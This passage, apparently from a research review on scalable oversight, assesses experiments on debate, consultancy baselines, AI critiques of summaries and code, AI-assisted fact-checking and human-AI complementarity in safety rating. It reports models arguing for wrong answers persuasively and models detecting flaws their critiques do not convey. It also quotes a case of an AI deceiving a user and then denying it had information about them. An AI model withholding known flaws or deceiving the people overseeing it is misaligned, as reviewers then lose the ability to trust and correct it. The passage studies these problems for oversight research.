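The deference baseline makes these results look much less impressive. Carro and colleagues gave the same choices, without a debate, to five commercial AI models they had selected as weaker than the debaters. These models were right between 85% and 93% of the time, so a participant who asked one of them would have done far better than participants did after reading a debate. People therefore failed to extract most of the information the AI had, although debate can still be useful because it is meant to help when nobody can assume that the AI is honest.

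### Why consultancy is an easy baseline to beat

Most debate experiments use consultancy as their baseline and assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This is meant to make the consultant's choice of answer uninformative, so that people can benefit only from the evidence and arguments. It also gives researchers equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases. Michael and colleagues describe this setup as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is.

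But the rule also holds down the baseline. The results from Rahman and colleagues show how much depends on whether the consultant is right:

| Consultant argued for | Sessions | People right before | People right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The overall accuracy of 60% averages these two very different results. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so an accurate and honest AI will defend the right one much more often. If people responded as they did in this experiment, their accuracy would be 84% times the share of questions the AI gets right, plus 37% times the share it gets wrong.

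| Share of answers the AI gets right | Always accepting the AI's answer | Open consultancy (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |

Debate reached 70% accuracy in this experiment, so open consultancy would match it once the AI was right about 70% of the time. Above that, people would do even better by accepting the AI's answer without weighing the arguments. The projection is probably too low for accurate AI systems, because people would trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, though they would also be easier to mislead when it was wrong.

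The results also depend on how well the consultant lies. In the hidden-story experiment, dishonest human consultants fooled reviewers 40% of the time. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that reviewers were right 87% of the time when it did, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. This helps explain why AI consultancy did as well as AI debate. Recchia and colleagues report that in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. The advantage of debate over assigned consultancy can therefore grow just because the consultant gets better at deception, even if people learn no more from debate than before.

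In another baseline, the judge sees a separate case for each answer, with no rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this double consultancy. Its results are about the format, not specifically about human reviewers.

| Judge's accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
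| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, almost all of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the reviewer seeing both sides. On the harder ones, the exchange between the debaters may have added as much as 4 points. An experiment that compares debate only with a single consultant can't separate these two effects.

Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a frontier model acting as an open consultant. Their own experiments tested only simple methods, so they provide little evidence about whether a full debate could beat this baseline.

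Open consultancy has the opposite weakness, since a good result may just mean that the AI happened to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that improvement over consultancy is the wrong way to score oversight methods for AI alignment. It proposes measuring how strongly a method rewards an AI for telling the truth instead of deceiving the judge. A method that adds little to what reviewers know today can still score well on this measure if training with it would make the AI's future answers more honest.

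## Experiments with AI critiques of summaries and code

When an AI model critiques a summary or a program, the reviewer can usually see everything the model can, so the critique contributes attention or reasoning rather than access to hidden text. Whether a flaw it points out counts as new information depends on how hard the reviewer would otherwise have looked. For example, someone who spends five minutes on a program may miss a bug they would have found in twenty.

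### Critiques of summaries

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries that each covered one aspect of a text (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. The model learned by imitating critiques written by OpenAI's contractors.

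Contractors from the same pool then acted as reviewers and listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could copy any of them into their own list with a click. The summaries came from the model, from a person writing honestly, or from the same person trying to mislead the reader with a flaw that was hard to spot.

For every 100 flaws that unaided reviewers listed, assisted reviewers listed about 150, of which about 100 were AI critiques they had adopted. Assisted reviewers would have found only about 100 flaws without help, so about 50 of the 150 must have been new to them. If they would have found the flaws they wrote themselves even without help, at least half of the AI critiques they adopted were new.

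A longer list of flaws is better only if the extra flaws are real. To check whether they were, the people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaws they had planted, usually one per summary, and judged the reviewers' lists.

| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
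| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and "novel" flaws per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The 18-point gain on planted flaws is fairly good evidence that reviewers benefited, since its standard error is about 7 points and they took little extra time. "Novel" in the last row apparently means that the summary's writer hadn't listed the flaw. The increase in that row is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

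Even with the AI's help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had been instructed to work long enough to catch every flaw at least 90% of the time, so they were evidently poor judges of when they had finished.

Reviewers without critiques found a flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries, while reviewers with critiques found one in 78% and gave lower ratings (4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6). The critiques must therefore have changed the overall verdict in at least 24% of cases. We don't know how many of these changes were improvements, because nobody had established which summaries were flawed. We also can't tell which verdicts changed, because different people reviewed with and without critiques.

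Saunders and colleagues released the critiques that reviewers saw, adopted and wrote. Someone could use this data to calculate a novelty rate by matching the AI's critiques against those an unaided reviewer wrote for the same summary.

Finding more flaws does not always lead to better decisions. The researchers had first tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two summaries, and they treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the right answer. Human-written critiques improved accuracy, but any effect of the model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

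The model had learned by imitating the contractors, so it was also unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written. It probably drew attention to flaws that at least one other contractor would have noticed. A second human reviewer might have pointed out much the same flaws, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't report

A model may be able to tell that a summary is bad and still write a critique that only mentions a spelling mistake. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much information gets lost this way by comparing three abilities:

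- **Generation:** the average quality of the model's summaries.
- **Discrimination:** the quality when the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the quality when the model writes two summaries and a critique of each, a person judges how valid and serious the critiques are, and the summary with the less serious critique wins.

Suppose these scores were 5.0, 5.4 and 5.2 out of 7. The gap of 0.2 between discrimination and critique would suggest that the model could detect some flaws that its critiques didn't convey.

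On summaries, models did better at discrimination than at critique, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew larger. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination also did better than critique on logic puzzles, but it did worse on addition and reading comprehension.

The gap is a rough measure. A model might recognise the style of a careless writer and correctly expect a bad summary without detecting any particular flaw. On the other hand, a person checks the critiques, which raises the critique score and makes the gap look smaller.

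A company could recover some of the lost information by showing reviewers the model's probability of a flaw alongside its critique. But the gap doesn't measure added information, v(A|H), because it doesn't account for what the reviewer already knows. The reviewer may have already found the flaws the model leaves out.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar gap in code by training models to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, AI critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model whether code is flawed therefore does not reveal everything it can detect.

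### Critiques of code

The critic in that paper was CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. These contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

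The tests used "inserted" bugs, which contractors had planted, and "detected" bugs, which were mistakes ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had caught.

The best-known result is that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with detected bugs. This compares the AI alone with people alone, so it doesn't show what the AI adds to a reviewer. Other results do compare assisted with unaided reviewers:

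| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| AI alone and people alone | Raters preferred the AI's critique in 62.8% of cases (detected bugs) |
| AI alone and people alone | The AI caught many more inserted bugs |
| People with and without the AI | Raters preferred the assisted critique in 60.4% of cases (detected bugs) |
| People with and without the AI | Assisted critiques left out fewer serious problems |
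| People with and without the AI | No significant gain in choosing the correct program |

The 60% figure in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique. The announcement describes it as how often people with help "outperform" those without, but it doesn't measure how often the assisted person caught more bugs.

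Assisted reviewers started with a draft containing CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted these comments and less often added their own. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT alone invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people working alone, and the teams fell in between. The AI therefore helped people find more bugs, and people mainly helped by removing its false claims. McAleese and colleagues chart the rates of caught and invented bugs but don't give exact figures.

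The last row of the table comes from the most direct test of whether critiques improve decisions. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem without running either. One solution passed the tests and the other failed. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help. The researchers had sampled many attempts to get a correct solution but only one critique per solution. They suspect the critic had too little computing power to find such difficult bugs.

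The paper also comes close to measuring a decision-change rate. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

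The difference between 24% and 6% overstates what the critiques added, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, reviewers would have lowered the ratings of 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the total, which is the same share as after a second look without critiques. A fairer test would show the answers CriticGPT flagged to other people without the critiques.

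OpenAI did not release the data, so outsiders can't calculate a novelty rate. The detected bugs would be a poor basis for one anyway, because a person had already found every bug in the set.

### Do reviewers look only where the AI points?

A list of flaws may discourage reviewers from looking elsewhere. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing 48 planted issues in total. For each program, a developer had either no help, a review by GPT-4, or a "complete" review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told participants that an AI had written them.

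| 24 reviews in each condition | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Distinct lines of code that drew comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who saw them found very few others. GPT-4 may have listed only issues that developers would have found anyway, much like assistant R, or it may have listed new ones but led developers to search less. If GPT-4 and unaided developers had found issues independently, their combined lists would have covered about 71%, so a result of 50% would mean that reduced searching had cancelled the whole benefit.

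The average results can't distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers released the reviews. Someone could check whether developers who were given GPT-4's review were less likely to find the issues it had missed.

The lines that developers commented on suggest that the AI did affect where they looked. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with AI help as without it, but people who had seen the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines. The AI also drew attention to new places, since 181 of the 371 lines that the GPT-4 group commented on drew no comments from either of the other groups. The overlap between reviewers could be a problem for a company that uses several per program, because part of the value of having several is that they notice different things.

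Developers with GPT-4's review reported 4.1 more issues than unaided developers and kept 7.1 of the issues GPT-4 raised. By the same reasoning as for the summaries, a rough estimate is that at least 58% of the issues they kept were new to them. But they found no more of the planted issues than unaided developers did. Two other developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average for severity, on a scale from 1 to 3, and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. A high novelty rate can therefore come mostly from minor issues.

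The experiment was small, and the 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4's review runs from about half to about double the odds of finding a planted issue, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. The results with complete reviews suggest that narrower attention may do little harm when the AI misses nothing important, although no real assistant can guarantee that.

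Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI's review only after they have finished their own, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers tried one tool that gave them an AI review at the start and another that they could consult on demand. They generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool would help them catch more bugs.

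Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 85 people reviewed code with or without another reviewer's comments. The comments helped reviewers notice particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

Reading the same AI critique may also make people's judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same critique of a conference paper gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to show that the critique caused the agreement, but a company could easily test this by comparing the spread of ratings with and without an assistant.

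### Newer critics and newer evidence

OpenAI has since built a much more capable code reviewer, which can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using tools that waste their time. They want the reviewer to report a problem only when this is worthwhile on average:

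expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This formula doesn't explicitly account for what the developer already knows. A comment saves much less if the developer would have found the bug anyway, so the company could multiply the first term by the probability that the developer would have missed it.

The evidence on what this tool adds is encouraging but weak. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer code changes now need subsequent bug fixes, but they had no control group. They also tested how many known issues the tool could find with different amounts of computing power. They acknowledge that this test includes only issues people had already identified, so it can't show whether any new findings are correct. They warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

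*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with human ones on 179 code changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. No reviewer in the study used ChatGPT's comments, so the results don't show whether the comments would have led to better reviews.

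*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) also tested whether people can judge AI work better by critiquing critiques. An AI answered 46.1% of a set of maths exam questions correctly, and people working alone did worse. People who critiqued the AI's answers reached 53.1%, and a further round of critique brought them to 56.3%. Both scores beat the deference baseline of 46.1%. The gain from the further round is less certain, because the percentages suggest a test of 128 questions, so the gain would be only four more correct answers.

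There is little recent evidence on where reviewers look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), which tests AI code reviewers on bug detection, still cites the experiment with 29 developers as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. Repeating that experiment with a current model would be very useful, particularly if the researchers reported separately how often people found the issues the AI had missed.

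### Are planted flaws a fair test?

Planting a flaw gives researchers a known answer to check critiques against. Saunders and colleagues point out that without one, a good critique of a bad summary can be hard to distinguish from a misleading critique of a good summary. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a planted bug. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for oversight research, argues that studies of critique and debate could benefit from such descriptions of known flaws.

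But planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. The inserted bugs in the CriticGPT experiments were more severe and harder for people to catch than the detected ones. Contractors were also told to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the AI too. The detected bugs were skewed toward easier ones, because they included only mistakes that a person had caught. Neither set represents the natural bugs that nobody has noticed, which a company most needs an assistant to find.

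Training on planted flaws can make the mismatch worse. McAleese and colleagues found that the basic version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A company that judged this critic only on planted bugs would overestimate how well it handled natural ones.

Planted flaws can also make an assistant look worse than it is, because a critique may identify a real flaw that nobody planted. Researchers can partly correct for this by having experts judge the additional flaws a critique reports, as Saunders et al. and Tufano et al. did.

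Despite these problems, experiments with planted flaws probably aren't completely misleading. In the summary experiment, AI critiques led reviewers to list more flaws in ordinary summaries as well as misleading ones. The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over to flaws that weren't planted, since it depends on which flaws the researchers chose.

A company could avoid some of these problems by using real bugs that its reviewers missed and that were found later. It could give the original code to new reviewers, some with the assistant and some without. It would still need the unaided group, because a bug that one reviewer missed may be obvious to another.

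## Experiments in fact-checking and safety rating

The critique experiments could not show which part of a critique was useful, because they compared reviewers who saw a whole critique with reviewers who saw none. The usefulness of each part is easier to study in fact-checking, where an assistant's report on a claim usually contains search results, quotations, reasoning and a verdict. Researchers can show reviewers some of these parts and hide the others.

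In a study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues had reviewers judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the right answer.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

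The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual reviewers working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote of unaided reviewers was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore planned to accept the AI's verdict on the other sentences and have people judge these 280. They wanted to know whether the assistant could still help people on sentences where it was less accurate than they were.

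### Ten versions of the same report

The researchers gave ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, different amounts of help. One group had none. A second saw only the search results, and a third also saw the quotations the assistant had selected as evidence. Six more saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, as in a short debate. Everyone could also research the sentences online, so the assistant had to improve on ordinary web search.

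In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) explained why the team looked at cases where the AI was right separately from cases where it was wrong. An assistant can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at the cases it gets wrong.

| Reviewers' accuracy on the 280 sentences | Overall | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
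| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. The paper gives overall accuracy without help as 69.3% in one figure caption but repeatedly as 67.3% in the appendix. Only 67.3% fits the separate results for sentences the AI got right and wrong, so the gain from search results and evidence was about 6 points, not the 4 implied by the caption.

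This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Most of the gain came from sentences the AI had judged correctly. On the others, accuracy was slightly higher than without help, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Each group made an estimated 470 judgments on those sentences, so the data are also consistent with a loss of 3 or 4 points.

Verdicts made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Reviewers who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and far worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this harm. When the AI was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score but no reasons also did statistically significant harm, while the harm from a verdict alone fell just short of statistical significance.

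The two opposing reports neither helped nor clearly hurt. Unlike reviewers in the debates about hidden stories, these people could look up the facts themselves. They also had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

### Finding the useful part

Search results alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points, and adding the selected quotations raised it by another 4.6. This suggests that the assistant was most useful for picking out a few relevant passages from what it had found. Extra time probably doesn't explain the gain, because people spent the longest on each sentence when they saw only search results, which barely helped.

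Removing parts of the assistant's report shows which information people can use, not how much information each part contains. An ideal user could ignore any part that didn't help, so the full report must offer at least as much added information as the evidence alone. If people really do worse with the full report, it is because the behavioural penalty is larger.

Support for this ranking of the parts is fairly weak. The differences between the evidence group and most of the other assisted groups, including the one with only search results, were not statistically significant. The researchers also compared each of nine displays to no assistance without correcting for multiple comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.023 or lower would be about 19%.

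Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a bonus for accurate reviewers. Accuracy was 72.4% with search results and evidence and 68.9% without help. This gain was smaller than in the original experiment and was not significant. Verdicts with reasoning still caused over-reliance.

### A wrong verdict can rest on good evidence

The researchers scored the AI as right or wrong based on its final verdict. They point out that the AI may find sound evidence but reach a wrong verdict through a mistake in reasoning. In an example of the assistant's output, one quotation gives an adult's daily need for vitamin C as 40 mg and another gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. An AI could find both and still wrongly reject the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. A reviewer who saw only the quotations would probably judge the claim correctly.

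The 64.0% accuracy for sentences the AI got wrong may therefore combine help from good quotations on some sentences with harm from misleading ones on others. To separate these effects, someone would have to judge whether the evidence for each sentence was sound, without looking at the AI's verdict.

This would also show when hiding the verdict is a good idea. Hiding it should help most when the AI searches well but reasons badly. If the AI has found the wrong sources, reviewers may make the same mistake even if they don't see its verdict.

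### Do people read the evidence?

Reviewers can benefit from quotations only if they read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 people who each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw a verdict with a certainty score and could open the two documents it was based on. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

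People said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. But explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the documents. Of the people without a written explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people accepted the AI's verdict. Across the groups, they accepted 73.4% of its correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to the evidence protected people from over-relying on the AI. This is plausible, but every participant had both the verdict and the evidence, so the experiment can't show what each contributed. Jain and colleagues found substantial over-reliance among reviewers who had evidence as well as the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

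### When reviewers get better

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave of experiments with the same pool of reviewers, who by then had more practice.

| | Earlier waves | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Effect of search results and evidence on the 280 | +6.0 points | No significant effect |
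| Effect of the full report, with verdicts and confidence, on the 280 | No significant effect | −4.1 points |

Unaided reviewers in the later wave did about as well on the 280 sentences as reviewers with evidence had done earlier. The obvious interpretation is that people had learned to find much of what the assistant used to find for them. If so, the assistant's findings overlapped more with what reviewers could find themselves, and it had less to add, as if assistant C had become more like assistant R.

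The AI's verdicts still added information on the full set of sentences. Someone who always accepted them would have been right 87.7% of the time (the deference baseline), which is 12.6 percentage points better than unaided reviewers in the first wave and 5.0 points better than in the later one. If reviewers made the best use of what they knew, these differences are minimum values for the information the verdicts added. The lower minimum in the later wave is consistent with a decline in added information but doesn't prove it, because the true value could be above the minimum in either wave.

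Added information is never negative, so a drop in it can't explain why the full report became harmful. The 4.1-point loss therefore implies a behavioural penalty of at least that size. The same report may have done more damage in the later wave because the reviewers were better, and so had more correct judgments that a persuasive wrong verdict could overturn.

There are several other possible explanations for the lost benefit:

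- **Different people.** The less skilled or less interested reviewers may have left the pool. Average accuracy would then rise even if nobody had learned anything.
- **Memory of earlier help.** People could take part in more than one experiment. Some unaided reviewers may have seen the assistant's evidence for the same sentences before, which would raise the baseline.
- **Less attention to the assistant.** Practised reviewers may have skimmed its evidence. In that case the information was still there but they didn't use it.
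- **Chance.** The original benefit may have been smaller than it looked, since it was the best of nine results and only moderately significant.

Reviewers had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so anything they learned may not have come from this assistant. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could follow the same reviewers over time and keep some of them away from the assistant throughout. They could also estimate the added information using unaided decisions from each wave.

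The study's best overall accuracy was 91.3%, reached when people with search results and evidence judged the 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest. When the people had no help, accuracy was 89.3%. Practice may also account for about half of this 2-point gain, because the researchers collected the assisted judgments later and invited everyone who had taken part before. In the final wave, unaided reviewers reached 90.3% in the same arrangement, even though fewer people judged each sentence.

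An assistant's benefit may not last, so a company could keep sending a random sample of outputs to reviewers who work without the assistant. This would show whether reviewers' unaided performance was improving.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues tested a wider range of oversight tasks than fact-checking in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. For instance, people judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Across 3,957 items from eight datasets, 416 people made 35,613 judgments, three for each item without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the committee's answer.

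The researchers compared the committee with an AI model using two measures:

opportunity = share of items where the committee is right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of items where the committee is wrong and the AI is right

These names suit someone deciding whether to replace the AI's answer with a human one, which could correct a mistake or introduce one. For a reviewer with an assistant, the "risk" is the share of items on which the AI's verdict could help. In the invented example, this share is 3% for assistant R and 15% for assistant C. Each figure equals the assistant's added information because all the flags are correct.

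The results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the unaided committee were:

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committee was right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 78.0% of the time, so Sonnet's verdicts could add at most 15.5 points to the committee's accuracy. Assuming the committee's own answers reflected everything it knew, the verdicts could add at least 2.8 points, because the committee could have accepted all of them.

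The upper limit applies to a person who chooses between the two answers. Sonnet's reasons or evidence could in principle help with some of the 22.0% of items that both got wrong. But nobody can always tell which answer to believe, so the verdict's real value is probably well below 15.5 points.

The two measures also show the effect of overlapping errors. If the committee's and Sonnet's mistakes had been independent, the committee would have been wrong and Sonnet right on 24.5% of items. The actual figure was 15.5%, because they tended to find the same items hard. Sonnet's mistakes overlapped even more with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The correlation between the two models' mistakes was 0.60 on the test items, compared with 0.41 between each model's and the committee's.

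These percentages depend heavily on the tasks and on how good the AI is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found an opportunity of only 8.9% on a mixture of knowledge, reading and deception questions, where the AI was 19 points more accurate than people. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that AI models often got wrong, so their 12.7% doesn't estimate how often people could correct AI in ordinary use.

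### Help that made people agree with the AI

Shi and colleagues adapted two kinds of help from the earlier study. In the first, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. The answers were in random order, and people didn't see which one Sonnet preferred. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest for the person.

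| Committee accuracy | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but people agreed with the AI much more, including when it was wrong. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% when people were given candidate answers, and from 13.2% to about 8% when they were given smaller questions. People who had help were therefore much less useful as an independent check.

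A list of alternatives was supposed to make it easier to reject a wrong answer. But when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time when choosing the better of two chatbot replies. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so its arguments for the wrong answers were presumably more convincing than its arguments for the right ones.

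In one deception case, an AI told a user which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and its answer assumed the user was male. When the user then asked what gender it thought they were, it said it had no information. All three unaided reviewers recognised this as deceptive. Two of the three reviewers who saw Sonnet's candidate answers did not, although those answers included the correct reading.

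People often had little to do on the smaller questions. In a task about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of them, so people mostly checked its answers. Xu and colleagues had found a different problem with an earlier version. When the AI was given a conversation to check for deception, it asked about the conversation's subject, such as gardening, instead of whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the AI explain how each question was relevant to the task.

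### Is less correction always a loss?

Accuracy can fall on items the AI got wrong even when people haven't given up anything they knew. Suppose a reviewer has no idea how to answer a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses. The guesses will be right half the time on the items the AI got wrong. If the reviewer follows the AI instead, accuracy on those items drops from 50% to zero. But if the AI is right 65% of the time overall, following it is still better than guessing.

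The opportunity includes these lucky guesses, so it overstates how much people know that the AI doesn't. Mistakes in the answer key can also inflate it. In the task about chatbot replies, the answer key was based on the preference of someone who had taken part in the original conversation, but the reviewers didn't see the earlier messages.

The loss is more worrying on the robot tasks. Unaided committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while committees with candidate answers judged 81.2% correctly and those with smaller questions 84.9%. Help improved accuracy on safe plans, so overall accuracy on this dataset's held-out test items fell only from 84.7% to 82.6% with candidate answers and 84.1% with smaller questions. A company that considers an unsafe action much worse than an unnecessary refusal would still prefer the unaided committee.

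Xu and colleagues also describe their results as over-reliance, but their evidence for it is weaker. When they showed people the AI's two most likely answers, accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on items it got wrong. There is no sign that people did worse with the AI than they would have alone, even when it was wrong.

### How far to trust the comparisons

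Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. They collected the three sets of judgments in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Differences between the people could therefore be mistaken for effects of the help. On the robot tasks, for example, only 11 people supplied all 1,920 unaided judgments, so a few unusually careful reviewers could have raised the baseline considerably.

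They also warn that the AI answers used to sort the items were not the advice people saw. The separately tested models could search the web on the two factual datasets, but the assistants could not. On one of these datasets, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Without that dataset's 300 items, candidate answers would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8.

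A model's final answer can differ from the advice it gives people. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Gemini's own answer was correct, but the three people it assisted saw only its smaller questions and partial answers, and each reached a different wrong name. We therefore can't determine from the figures how much information people received from the assistants or how well they used it.

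The researchers corrected two errors that had distorted the comparison. Early data for one dataset had about seven unaided judgments per item but only three assisted ones. Pooling more judgments usually improves accuracy, so the help had appeared harmful. In another dataset, software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format but almost none of the answers from people given the smaller questions, which had made that form of help look better than it was. A company running its own trial should check that each group has the same number of usable judgments.

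Despite these problems, the large fall on items the AI got wrong is hard to dismiss, because it appeared with both models and both kinds of help. But it may not happen in every setting. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people checking the requirements for a court ruling against a party that hasn't responded to a claim. With AI help, they caught most of the AI's mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. The study counted over-reliance only when people with help followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided reviewers had judged correctly, which excluded mistakes that people also made without the AI.

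## Measuring added information without an answer key

Without an answer key, a company can still count new points and changed verdicts, but it can't tell which of them were improvements. This gap is serious because oversight matters most where nobody has the right answers. Four things can substitute for an answer key: slower expert judgment, later outcomes, agreement between independent reports, and the reviewer's judgment after further argument.

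### Expert judgment and later outcomes

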